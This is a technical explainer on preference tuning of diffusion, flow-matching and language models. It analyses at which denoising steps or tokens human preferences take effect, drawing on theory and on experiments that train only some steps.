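# Where in a multi-step generative process human preferences are learned

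## How images and text are generated step by step, and how preferences are trained in

Preference tuning is further training that makes a generative model more likely to produce the outputs people prefer. Developers apply it to image generators, which turn random noise into a picture through a few dozen small corrections, and to language models, which write a text one word or word-piece at a time. People usually compare only finished pictures or answers, but the model produces each one in many steps, and tuning can only work by changing those steps. Some researchers find that preferences are learned in the early steps, while others find that they are learned in the middle or late steps. Part of this disagreement comes from how the models and tuning methods work.

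### From noise to picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both start from a recipe for ruining a picture. Take a clean image x_0, draw an array of random Gaussian noise of the same size, and mix the two:

x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t · noise

At t = 0 the picture is intact, at t = 1 only noise remains, and at t = 0.5 the mixture is even. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, give this as the formula behind recent image and video models. Older diffusion models mix with other coefficients, but the difference is small in practice: Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, write the sampling steps of both families as one equation. (In many systems x is a compressed encoding of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. The argument is the same either way.)

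During training, the network receives the mixture x_t, the value of t and a text prompt, and predicts the velocity, v = noise − x_0, which is the direction from the picture towards the noise. The loss is the squared error between this prediction and the true velocity, which is known because the trainer made the mixture. Generation starts from pure noise at t = 1. The network computes the velocity, the sample moves a small distance in the opposite direction to a slightly lower t, and this repeats until t = 0. Each pass is called a denoising step, or timestep, and the whole sequence of states is called the trajectory. The same network, with the same weights, carries out every step. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Liu and colleagues use the default 40 steps to make final images and ten to make images for training.

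At any step, subtracting the estimated noise gives the clean-image prediction, x_t − t · v, which estimates the finished image. When t is high, many pictures could match the noisy image, and a network trained on squared error outputs roughly their average, so the prediction is blurry. It sharpens as t falls. The blur matters for any method that scores unfinished images. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) points out that blurry predictions are unlike the images that off-the-shelf scoring networks were built for.

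Samplers, the procedures that carry out the loop, are either deterministic or random. A deterministic sampler follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE), so the starting noise and the prompt determine the entire trajectory. A random sampler follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE). It adds fresh noise at every step and corrects for it so that, in theory, the distribution of possible states at each t is the same as under the ODE. Real samplers take finite steps, so the distributions match less closely in practice. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) found in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* that the random sampler in Flow-GRPO leaves visible noise in its images, which lowers their scores.

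Papers number the generation steps differently. In Flow-GRPO, t = 1 is noise and x_0 is the picture. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey of the methods that grew out of Flow-GRPO, uses x_0 for the noise and x_1 for the picture in its background section. Older diffusion papers count down from a large integer T. A "small timestep" can therefore mean opposite ends of the process in two papers about the same algorithm. Here, "early" always means high noise, at the start of generation, and "late" always means low noise, near the finished image. The formulas follow Flow-GRPO, with t falling from 1 to 0.

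### Why layout settles before texture

Any image can be split into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are slow changes across the canvas, such as a bright sky above dark ground; high frequencies are rapid ones, such as hair or film grain. In natural images the power at frequency k falls off roughly as 1/k^α. Xiao, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation*, put the exponent typically between 2 and 3, and found a similar decline in the compressed encodings of modern image and video models. Gaussian noise has the same power at every frequency. Savani and colleagues combine these facts with the noising formula to get the ratio of signal to noise at each frequency:

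SNR = ((1 − t)/t)² / k^α

If α = 2, and units are chosen so that the picture's component at k = 1 has the same power as the noise, the signal equals the noise in power when t = 1/(1 + k). This gives t = 0.5 for k = 1, t = 0.1 for k = 9 and about t = 0.03 for k = 31. Broad shapes therefore emerge from the noise first, and fine texture only near the end. This explanation dates back at least to *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (2022), and *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) supports it with measurements of high and low frequencies during denoising. *ProSpect* (2023) describes the order as layout, then content, then material and style.

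In *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, Wang and Vastola (2023) derive the same order by a different method that also covers features that are not simple frequencies. They solved the deterministic sampler exactly for Gaussian data. In their solution, a feature enters the clean-image prediction roughly when the noise variance has fallen to the scaled variance of that feature across the training data. Features that vary a lot, such as the layout of a scene or the direction a head faces, therefore appear before features that vary little, such as glasses or hair texture. The solution also predicts that disturbing the process early changes layout and content, while disturbing it late changes detail.

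Wang and Vastola's pictures show why this order, from outline to detail, is easy to miss. The noisy state x_t looks like a finished image being uncovered, while the clean-image prediction looks like a painting in progress. For the prompt "a portrait of an aristocrat", the prediction begins as a generic face-like shape, then gains blobs for hair and body. Facial hair appears, a blob above the face turns into a hat, and the fine detail of the face and clothes comes last. The Gaussian theory accurately describes the initial phase of generation in real pretrained models but is less accurate for the end.

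Xiao and colleagues used this order to speed up generation by running the early steps at low resolution, which cannot hold fine detail, and adding the high frequencies later. On the image model FLUX.1-dev with 50 steps, this made generation 1.66 times faster. The score from ImageReward, a model of human preference, fell from 1.095 to 1.049, and accuracy on GenEval, a test of whether the right objects appear in the right places, fell from 0.698 to 0.654. So leaving fine detail out of the early steps lowers both scores somewhat but preserves most of what they measure.

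Because images are generated from coarse to fine, a reasonable hypothesis is that preferences about composition are learned in the early steps and preferences about finish in the late ones. Theoretical work on "critical windows", short ranges of noise in which a particular feature gets decided, makes this hypothesis more precise. But the order in which features are generated does not establish what a person choosing between two pictures was responding to, or how a tuning method uses that choice.

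### Text, one token at a time

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The sampler picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. As in image generation, one network does every step, and a final judgement covers all of them. But ordinary decoding never revises a token, whereas a denoising step revises the entire canvas and can repair an earlier mistake. Text also has no noise level and is not guaranteed to develop from coarse to fine. An early token is one near the beginning of the response, and it may constrain everything after it or hardly matter.

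### Turning choices into a score

The raw material of preference tuning is usually a pile of comparisons. Annotators see two outputs for one prompt and choose. The standard way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every output has a hidden score r and that

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A reward model is a network fitted to comparisons of this kind. *ImageReward* (2023) used 137,000 comparisons by experts. PickScore came from a public web application, Pick-a-Pic, where users picked the better of two generated images, and the Human Preference Score (HPS) from another large collection of human choices, according to the summary in *An Evaluation Framework for Product Images Background Inpainting based on Human Feedback* (2024). The collections have since grown. Jiang,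 Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, count about 900,000 pairs in the second version of Pick-a-Pic.

Some rewards used in the same experiments do not measure human preferences. GenEval uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions, and Liu and colleagues use it directly as a training reward. A reward for correct object counts and a reward for visual appeal could well favour different steps, so an experiment's findings about timing may depend on which reward it used.

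A high score is not the only aim. Unconstrained, a model can drift towards odd images that happen to score well, or towards the same image over and over. The usual objective is therefore

maximise: average reward − β · KL(tuned model, base model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's outputs have moved from those of the base model, and β sets the price of moving. Not everyone pays it: Xue and colleagues leave the KL term out by default, having seen little difference without it.

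### Tuning on preference pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result: the model that maximises the objective above is the base model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Turn that around and the reward of a response equals β · log(tuned probability / base probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two responses to the same prompt that term cancels. Substituting into Bradley–Terry gives a loss with no reward model in it:

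loss = −log σ( β · [log-ratio of the winner − log-ratio of the loser] )

where each log-ratio compares the tuned model with the base. For a language model the log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, so one label for the whole response acts on every token in it.

Images are harder, because a diffusion model gives no cheap probability for a finished picture. One would have to consider every trajectory that could have led to it, and a preference dataset holds two finished pictures and no trajectories. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, set out how Diffusion-DPO, the version for images, gets round this. The log-ratio of a trajectory is a sum of one term per step. An inequality (Jensen's) lets the trainer replace the loss on the whole sum with the average loss on single terms, each multiplied by the number of steps T. So for each pair the trainer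 draws one timestep at random, with equal chances, mixes noise into both pictures at that level and computes

loss = −log σ( −β · T · ω_t · [(E_tuned − E_base) for the winner − (E_tuned − E_base) for the loser] )

Here E is the squared error in estimating the noise in that picture, and ω_t is a weight on the noise level. The loss falls when tuning improves the denoising of the winner more than that of the loser. (The choice of what the network predicts, be it noise, velocity or clean image, also acts as a hidden weight on timesteps.)

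Each pair of images has the same preference label at every noise level. Suppose an annotator chose the winner because its eyes were sharper. At t = 0.95, noise has erased almost all of that difference, but the loss still trains the network to treat one image as better than the other. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes later methods that improve alignment by dropping the assumption that the preference is the same at every step.

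### Reinforcement learning on the final score

Reinforcement learning treats generation as a series of decisions. In denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, the situation at each step is the prompt, the timestep and the unfinished image; the decision is the next, slightly cleaner image; and the reward is zero everywhere except at the end, where it is the score of the finished picture. This is a terminal reward. With a random sampler each single step has a simple Gaussian probability, which the computer can evaluate exactly even though the probability of the final image is out of reach. The basic update averages the following quantity over many trajectories:

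r(x_0) · Σ_t ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, prompt)

If a picture scores well, training makes every random move that led to it more likely, using the same multiplier for all of them.

Flow-GRPO applies reinforcement learning to flow-matching models, which normally use a deterministic sampler and so have no random steps for a reward to reinforce. Liu and colleagues replace it with an equivalent random sampler during training. For each prompt, they generate a group of images and convert each image's score into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then raise or lower the probability of each step according to the advantage, clipping the size of the update and applying a KL penalty at each step. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% on GenEval and from 59% to 92% on rendering text in images. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy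 Optimization* (2025) notes that an image's advantage is the same at every step of its trajectory.

### Sending the gradient back through the sampler

If the reward model is a neural network, we can compute how its score would change with each of the generator's weights and adjust the weights to raise the score. Clark and colleagues do this in DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning), which maximizes the average reward of the finished samples. Backpropagation carries the derivative from the score into the final image and back through all 50 denoising steps. On an aesthetic score, the DRaFT variants needed less than a two-hundredth of the work of DDPO. But derivatives passed through that many steps can explode, and Clark and colleagues got better results by backpropagating through only the last K steps. K = 1, the final step alone, was the most efficient use of computing time. ReFL, an earlier related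 method from the ImageReward paper, stops at a random step in the later part of generation, scores the clean image predicted there, and differentiates through that one step.

This method does not work directly for language models. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the objective is not differentiable because picking a token is a discrete choice.

### One score for many steps

Credit assignment means working out how much each step contributed to the final reward. The simpler methods do little of this. Diffusion-DPO uses the same label at every noise level, and DDPO and Flow-GRPO multiply every step by the same number. Full backpropagation gives each step its own derivative, but every derivative comes from the single final score, and truncated versions leave out the early steps.

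Savani and colleagues scored the clean-image prediction at every step of two trajectories for the same prompt. One trajectory's score dipped at t = 0.86 and recovered, the other's dropped sharply at t = 0.71, and both finished at about 0.90. Flow-GRPO would treat the two trajectories almost identically and reinforce the bad steps along with the good.

This complaint is fair, but in the basic policy gradient, giving every step the same credit does not bias the result. If a step's random moves don't affect the score, they are reinforced about as often in one direction as in the other, and the updates cancel over enough trajectories. Uniform credit does add noise, so training takes more computing time. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this noise varies across the trajectory, and shows that most of the methods above amount to one regression, which moves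 the network's output at each noise level towards the base model's output plus a nudge in the direction of higher expected reward. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the nudge and how strongly they apply it at each step. Estimates from scores alone, as in DDPO and Flow-GRPO, are unbiased but become noisier at late steps. Estimates that differentiate the score of a clean-image prediction, as in ReFL, have little noise but are severely biased at early steps, where the prediction is blurry. A method's results can therefore seem to show that preferences are learned at early steps, or at late ones, when they only reflect where that method's estimates are good.

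### Three questions that papers run together

"Where are preferences learned?" can mean at least three things.

1. At which step can one predict the preference? Here the researcher takes an unfinished image, usually by way of its clean-image prediction, and checks how well a score agrees with the score of the finished picture.
2. At which steps does training raise the reward? The direct test is to train on some noise levels only and compare the results.
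3. At which steps does the tuned model differ from the base model? To find out, one feeds both models the same unfinished image and measures the gap between their outputs.

The step at which a picture's preference score is easy to predict may not be the best step to train. Near the end of generation, the picture is almost finished, so its score is easy to predict but there is little left to change. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise already determines the picture, so an ideal predictor could in principle predict the score before the first denoising step, but that would not make the first step the right one to train.

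As is common in this literature, Savani and colleagues used reward predictions to guide training. On 256 GenEval prompts, they measured how much the predicted PickScore changes at each step. The largest changes came early, which they took to suggest that early decisions about composition drive most of the improvement in reward. They then gave each step credit according to its change, and training converged faster than with Flow-GRPO. This is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence about where preferences are learned, because predictions are also crudest at high noise and some of the early change may be measurement error.

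Training on one step can also change the model's behavior at other steps, because every step uses the same weights. When Clark and colleagues differentiate through only the final step, the update still alters the network that carries out the other 49, so the tuned model may behave differently at all 50.

How much a model appears to have changed at each step depends on how the change is measured. Liu and colleagues give a formula for the KL divergence of a single step in Flow-GRPO. With their noise setting and steps of equal length, this divergence is proportional to (1 − t)/t times the squared change in velocity. The same change in the network's output therefore counts 81 times as much at t = 0.1, late in generation, as at t = 0.9, early in generation. If training changed the velocity equally at every step, KL would show mostly late change, while a direct comparison of velocities would show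 equal change throughout. Flow-GRPO also uses this formula as its training penalty, so it penalizes a late change far more than an equal early one, even though it distributes its reward evenly across steps.

Lee and colleagues' regression makes it easier to see why a tuned model need not differ most from its base where the final reward is easiest to predict. Let V be the value of an unfinished image, roughly its expected final reward. Prediction is good where V leaves little uncertainty about the outcome. The ideal tuned model departs from the base in proportion to the slope of V, which is how much the expected reward would change if the unfinished image were slightly different. An unfinished image can be certain to score well while the slope is zero, so that no small change would help.

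The same questions apply to language models, with tokens in place of noise levels: how early the final score can be predicted from a partial response, which part of a response is worth training on, and which tokens change in probability after tuning.

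## What theory predicts about when a preference can take effect

The derivation of DPO relies on an exact solution to the usual tuning objective. Training only approximates that solution, but it shows what a perfectly tuned model would do at each step, and therefore which steps a preference has to change.

### The ideal tuned model

With p for the base model's distribution over finished outputs and r(x) for the reward of an output x, that solution is

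p\*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where the rescaling constant Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's outputs. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, gives a short proof. For any candidate model q, writing out the definition of the KL divergence and rearranging gives

average reward of q − β · KL(q, p) = β · log Z − β · KL(q, p\*)

The first term on the right is the same for every q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best q is p\*.

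Ideal tuning therefore only reweights outputs that the base model could already produce. If one picture scores one point higher than another, tuning with β = 0.5 multiplies its probability relative to the other's by e², about 7.4. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Many methods aim at this distribution, including the one in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025). The formula doesn't include generation steps, so any prediction about timing has to come from how the generator builds its outputs.

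### The ideal correction at an unfinished step

Suppose generation has reached an unfinished image x_t. Let h(x_t) be the average of exp(r/β) over all the finished images that the base model might produce from there. Lu shows that the ideal model chooses the next state with probability

p\*(next | x_t) = p(next | x_t) · h(next) / h(x_t)

The ideal model reweights every complete trajectory by exp(r/β). Adding up all the ways to finish from a given next state yields h(next), and dividing by h(x_t) makes the probabilities sum to one. The rule holds for any process in which the next state depends only on the current one, whether or not the noise is Gaussian. This includes a language model if the state is the whole text so far. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024), a tutorial, writes the same rule in terms of β · log h, which it calls the soft value.

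For a diffusion model taking small steps, the correction becomes a push in the direction that raises log h fastest. When differences in reward are small compared with β, h is roughly 1 + V/β, where V is the expected final reward, and the push is the slope of V divided by β. This is the weak-tuning case described by the previous section's rule about the slope of V.

Under strong tuning, h and V can rank unfinished images differently. Suppose β = 0.25 and one unfinished image always leads to a score of 0.5, while another leads to a score of 0 or 1 with equal chances. Both have V = 0.5, but h is e² ≈ 7.4 for the first and (1 + e⁴)/2 ≈ 27.8 for the second, so the ideal model favours the second almost fourfold. This works because the model's later steps will steer the second image towards a score of 1.

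Computing h exactly would require finishing each unfinished image many times. A common shortcut, also used in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025), is to score the clean-image prediction instead. This works well near the end of generation but less well at high noise, where the prediction is a blurry average of the possible pictures and its score can be far from their average score.

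### What each step costs

The KL divergence also splits by step. The probability of a whole random trajectory is a product of one-step probabilities, a factorisation that Sohal, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DIA*, write out for robot controllers that generate movements by denoising. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so

KL(trajectories) = KL(starting states) + Σ_t average KL(tuned next step, base next step)

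with the average taken over the states that the tuned model visits. For text, the terms are the tokens, and the starting state is the prompt, which both models share.

A finished text response contains every token that led to it, so the sum over tokens equals the KL divergence between finished responses. For images, many trajectories can lead to the same picture, so the trajectory KL is at least as large as the KL between finished pictures. The ideal model makes the two equal because it reweights trajectories only by the picture they produce.

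That ideal model would also reweight the starting noise if some noise tends to lead to better pictures. Ordinary tuning doesn't change the distribution of starting noise. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) shows that adding a trajectory KL penalty then produces a biased distribution instead of p\*. To fix this, it adds a particular amount of random noise at each step, so that the finished picture is independent of the starting noise. The bias disappears with this "memoryless" sampler because no starting noise is better than another.

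With a deterministic sampler, the total KL divergence can't be split into per-step terms this way. The current state x_t fully determines the next one. If tuning moves that next state even slightly, the one-step distributions of the tuned and original models no longer overlap, and the KL divergence between them is infinite, even though the final images may barely change. One can still compare the two models' velocities at each noise level.

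### How much of the reward each step settles

With a random sampler, V starts near the average reward and ends at the actual reward. Each step moves it up or down by an amount that averages zero, since V would already include any rise that one could foresee. For the same reason, the movements at different steps are uncorrelated. The law of total variance then gives

Var(r) = Var(V at the start) + Σ_t average Var(V at the next step | x_t)

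Each term in the sum is how much of the uncertainty about the final reward one step resolves. Sohal and colleagues use the change in V as the credit for a step. *VGAS* (2026) relies on the same cancellation for generators that fill in masked tokens, where the changes add up to the final reward minus a starting value that is the same for every trajectory. *MMR1* (2025) divides the variance of a language model's reward into two parts, one due to differences between chains of reasoning and one that remains after the chain is fixed.

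This variance also determines where the ideal model departs from the base model. Put the rule for the ideal step into the definition of KL, assume that rewards vary little compared with β, and the KL at a step comes out as approximately

Var(V at the next step | x_t) / (2β²)

In a weakly tuned ideal model, most of the KL divergence comes from the steps that resolve the most uncertainty about the reward. These are the steps where predictions of the reward improve fastest, rather than the later steps where the predictions are already good.

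With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise accounts for all of the variance. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (Beyler and Bach, 2026) compares this with a memoryless sampler on a mixture of two clusters. Under the memoryless sampler, a trajectory's final cluster remains undecided until a limited range of noise levels and is clear afterwards, whereas under the deterministic sampler it is fixed from the start. The point at which a feature is decided can therefore depend on the sampler, even when the network and the distribution of images at every noise level are the same.

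### Layout and texture seen through noise

A small example shows how the content of a preference affects when it can take effect. The example reduces a picture to two independent features. Layout is +4 or −4 and texture is +0.5 or −0.5, with both signs equally likely. Each feature is observed with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The best guess at a feature's sign is the sign of its noisy value. This guess is right with probability Φ(amplitude/σ), where the amplitude is 4 for layout and 0.5 for texture, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

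In the flow-matching formula, dividing x_t by (1 − t) gives the clean picture plus noise with σ = t/(1 − t). The second column below lists this σ. The last two columns show the share of the reward's variance settled by that point, assuming that the reward depends only on the column's feature and that a random sampler exactly reverses the noising.

| σ | t | Layout guessed correctly | Texture guessed correctly | Layout variance settled | Texture variance settled |
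|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 93% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | about 1 | 0.84 | about 100% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | about 1 | 0.98 | about 100% | 93% |

When a preference can take effect depends on what people care about. If they care only about layout, 93% of the outcome is settled by the time t has fallen to 0.67, and an ideally tuned model has little to do after that. If they care only about texture, 6% is settled by then, and most of the rest is settled between t = 0.67 and t = 0.2. If they weigh the two equally, about half is settled at t = 0.67.

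The relevant amplitude is the total over the whole canvas. A faint pattern with a contrast of 0.01 at each of 10,000 pixels has an amplitude of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, twice that of the texture in the example. A fine pattern that fills the background may therefore settle before a small object does, so fine patterns do not always settle late.

### How a preference about detail can change the layout

The example treats layout and texture as independent. In real images they often go together, and when they do, a reward for a detail also affects the early steps.

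In an example from Beyler and Bach, the base model produces two equally common clusters of points, both centred on a horizontal line, with variances of 0.25 and 0.5. The reward is higher the closer a point lies to the line. Squeezing both clusters toward the line would be enough to raise the reward, but p\* also moves probability to the tighter cluster, because its points score better on average. With β = 0.25, the tighter cluster's share rises from 50% to 55%. The distance between the clusters doesn't affect this result.

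The same effect was much larger with images of handwritten digits and a reward for brightness. Tuning for this detail with ordinary adjoint matching raised the average brightness to 0.176 but also changed the content, so that 18.0% of the images were zeros and only 3.4% were ones. A digit's class settles before its brightness does, and a small push early in generation is enough to turn what would have become a one into a digit with more ink.

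Their remedy uses the split of the KL by step to penalise departures from the base model more heavily at early steps than at late ones. They prove that this amounts to penalising the KL of the early part of the trajectory a second time. When the heavier penalty lasted until t fell to 0.55, the model reached a slightly higher brightness, 0.180, with 10.5% zeros and 9.1% ones. In the cluster experiment, a very heavy penalty preserved the balance when it lasted until t = 0.5 or later. It made little difference when it ended at t = 0.75, since the clusters had not yet separated. These are small test problems, but they show that the steps at which a preference takes effect depend both on the preference and on how the developer penalises change.

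### Critical windows

The two-feature example assumes that each feature is a simple plus or minus. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) proves a similar result for data made up of many groups. It starts from a thought experiment in which we add noise to a picture of a brown cat for a time T, then denoise it with fresh randomness. We get a brown cat back if T is small, but might get anything if T is large. For some range of T in between, the result may reliably be a cat, but of any colour.

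Their theorem defines this range by two conditions on T, which must be large enough that noised brown cats are indistinguishable from noised cats in general, and small enough that noised cats are still distinguishable from everything else. If both conditions hold, the result is close to a random draw from all the cats. The proof assumes a perfect denoiser running in continuous time. It also assumes that certain averages are finite, that the densities are smooth enough, and that each group has a single peak with tails at least as thin as a Gaussian's (strong log-concavity). A broad category such as "cat" may consist of many of these groups.

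For Gaussian groups of unit variance, apart from correction terms, the lower limit on T is about the logarithm of the largest distance between brown cats and other cats, and the upper limit is about the logarithm of the smallest distance between a cat and a non-cat. The limits are logarithmic because the noising process shrinks the picture by a factor of e^(−T), so a gap of size D shrinks to about the size of the noise at around T = ln D. In one of Li and Chen's tests, four clusters lie on a line in two pairs. The clusters in each pair are 200 apart and the pairs are 29,800 apart, so the two logarithms are about 5.3 and 10.3. If the distances within a category are as large as the distance to its neighbours, the theorem does not guarantee a range of T between the two limits.

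*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) drops the assumptions about the shape of the groups and extends the result to language models. Its theory covers any generator that reverses a gradual loss of information, provided each stage of the loss depends only on the stage before. The loss comes from adding noise in a diffusion model and from deleting the last token in a language model, so the language-model version of the cat experiment is to cut off the end of a story and let the model write it again. The proof relies mainly on the fact that running the same process on two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart.

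They define a critical window as the interval in which the generator goes from sampling a wide group to sampling a narrower one within it. For two unit-variance Gaussians centred at μ and −μ, the window runs from

T = ln‖μ‖ + ln 2 + ln(1/ε) down to T = ln‖μ‖ − ln ln(1/(2ε²))

where ε sets the error one is willing to accept. Its position depends on the separation of the groups, and its width only on ε. "Narrow" needs some care, though. At ε = 0.1 the two ends differ by about 4.4, which corresponds to a nearly 80-fold change in the ratio of noise to picture. The guarantee is that the window does not widen as the pictures get larger or the groups move further apart. In the two-feature example the real transition is quicker: a fourfold drop in noise, from twice the amplitude to half of it, takes the chance of a correct guess from 0.69 to 0.98.

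Text can have many more windows than an image because each token can be a new independent choice. In an image, noise shrinks all the distances at once, which leaves few separate levels of choice. Li and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complete five sentences by choosing between two words, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". When they cut the response at different points and regenerated the rest, the chance of getting the same answers again jumped exactly where the model chose a word.

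They then repeated the procedure with reasoning problems, cutting each response at regular fractions of its length and regenerating the rest 100 times from each cut. On the MATH benchmark, the chance of reaching the same answer rose by more than 50 percentage points from one cut to the next in 42.2% of Llama's responses, 30.2% of Phi-3's and 16.6% of Qwen-2.5's. These jumps were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. They occurred wherever the decisive formula appeared, which varied between responses, so an average over token positions could miss them. *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (2026) extends the idea to language models that denoise text and gives a statistic for finding a window.

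In trained image generators, the order in which features are decided matches the theory fairly well. Li and Chen noised and denoised pictures of cars made by Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 500 steps between picture and pure noise. They measured which features survived using CLIP, a network that matches images to captions. The background changed mostly between steps 480 and 490, the car's size between 470 and 490, and its colour between 450 and 470. In portraits of laboratory technicians, on a scale of 100 steps, agreement with the original on the person's gender fell from over 80% to about 50% between steps 80 and 84. Li and Chen call these experiments preliminary.

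In *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, Khilar (2026) made a more careful measurement on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Khilar paused 320 generations at 12 noise levels, restarted each paused image 12 times and classified the results. Khilar counted an image as decided at a given noise level if at least 11 of the 12 restarts matched its final outcome at that level and every lower one. The median noise level below which images were decided was σ = 2.4 for vehicle or animal and σ = 1.1 for the exact class.

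A class label also has more effect inside a certain window of the process than outside it. In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026), an image generator that received its label only during a middle stretch covering half the process still drew a recognisable golden retriever. When it received the label only outside that stretch, the result was much worse, although local textures could still look plausible. A class label specifies content, however, and a preference for sharper fur would presumably have a different window.

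### What the theory leaves out

Li and Chen point out that their theorem needs distinct groups, but many features people care about, such as colour, height or pose, vary continuously. As more noise is added to a picture of an orange car before denoising, the car will turn red or yellow well before it turns purple, so its colour isn't decided at a single moment.

Trained networks also depart from the ideal, so the timing of a decision can depend on the network and the sampler as well as the data. Khilar found that DDPM, an older diffusion model, committed to a class at noise levels about 20% lower than its training data implied, even after adjusting for the classes it generated too often. EDM, a newer model, matched its data closely apart from such class imbalances, but a coarse 256-step random sampler roughly doubled those imbalances.

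The theory assumes the reward is correct. If a reward model overrates some kind of picture by 0.3 points and β is 0.1, p\* makes those pictures about 20 times too likely relative to the rest. The ideal tuned model would then change most at the steps that determine the features that caused the error, and those features may have little to do with what people prefer.

The theory also does not cover how hard the correction is to learn. A training method with a limited budget may gain more from steps where the ideal correction is smaller but easier to estimate.

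The formulas give each step its own correction, but real models share one set of weights across all steps. Beyler and Bach therefore penalise changes to the early steps directly instead of just leaving those steps out of the training loss.

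## Experiments that train only some of the denoising steps

The most direct way to find out which denoising steps are worth training is to train only some of them. A researcher tunes several copies of one model with the same reward and method, but computes the training loss on different noise levels for each copy. Each copy then generates images using all its steps, and the researcher compares the scores. The comparison is easiest to interpret when every copy trains on the same number of steps, but not all experiments do this.

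### Early, middle and late windows

Xue and colleagues compared five versions of DanceGRPO, which, like Flow-GRPO, applies one advantage per image to every step it trains. They tuned a version of the video model HunyuanVideo that makes single images, using the preference score HPS-v2.1 as the reward. The five versions trained on the first 30% of steps, a random 30%, the final 40%, a random 60%, and all of them. The first 30% contributed disproportionately to the reward, but training on them alone gave a worse result than training on all steps. Xue and colleagues think this is because the model gets too little training in late refinement.

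The late copy had more steps to train on than the early one, so the early steps' advantage does not come from their number. The random copies differ from both because DanceGRPO draws new steps as training goes on, so a random 30% eventually covers the whole trajectory with fewer updates. Xue and colleagues' final recipe skips a random 40% of steps each time, which saves computing time while still training on every part of the process.

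*Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (Kim, Wi and colleagues, 2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a method similar to DanceGRPO, training all 50 steps in some runs and a 20-step window in others. The reward favoured unusual images and did not measure human taste. To score how unusual an image was, the researchers added heavy noise to it, denoised it in a single jump and measured how far the result was from the original. They then tested the tuned models by using them to classify photographs, choosing the label that gave the smallest error in predicting added noise. The table gives the accuracy on two sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

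| Steps trained | Unusual photographs | Typical photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 73.1% | 79.2% |
| Early (0–20) | 81.7% | 82.5% |
| Middle (15–35) | 79.9% | 78.3% |
| Late (30–50) | 73.8% | 78.2% |
| All (0–50) | 80.6% | 82.7% |

One percentage point is ten photographs, so early training and full training are roughly tied, while late training achieved almost nothing. The choice of reward probably contributed to these results. Heavy noise removes almost everything but coarse structure, so denoising in a single jump recovers little else, and the reward mostly measures how unusual that structure is. A reward for crisp texture might have ranked the training windows differently.

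Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Alignment for Diffusion Model via Explicit Denoised Distribution Estimation*, instead favour the middle. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pairs from Pick-a-Pic and measured the CLIP score, which rates how well an image matches its prompt. The base model scored 0.320, and training on all 1,000 noise levels raised this to 0.331. Training on any single tenth of the noise levels gave no clear improvement, but training on steps 200 to 700 gave 0.332. (Step 1,000 is pure noise here, so this run left out the noisiest 300 levels and the cleanest 200.)

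The difference between 0.331 and 0.332 is negligible, since scores vary by about 0.07 from image to image. Training on the middle half of the noise levels therefore matched full training on this score. The experiment doesn't show whether the middle half is the best half, because Shi and colleagues compared it with the full range and with slices a fifth of its size, but not with an early or late half.

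Shi and colleagues ran this comparison to support their own training loss, which favours the middle steps without explicit weights. Diffusion-DPO compares the tuned and base models by their error at a single step. Shi and colleagues instead compare them by the error in the clean-image prediction, and add a correction for all the preceding steps. The prediction error term is largest at early steps, because an error in the estimated noise causes a larger error in the predicted image when the current image is mostly noise. The correction accumulates over the trajectory, so it is largest at late steps. Large values of either term push the logistic function in the loss towards its flat region, where the gradient is small, so most of the training signal comes from the middle steps.

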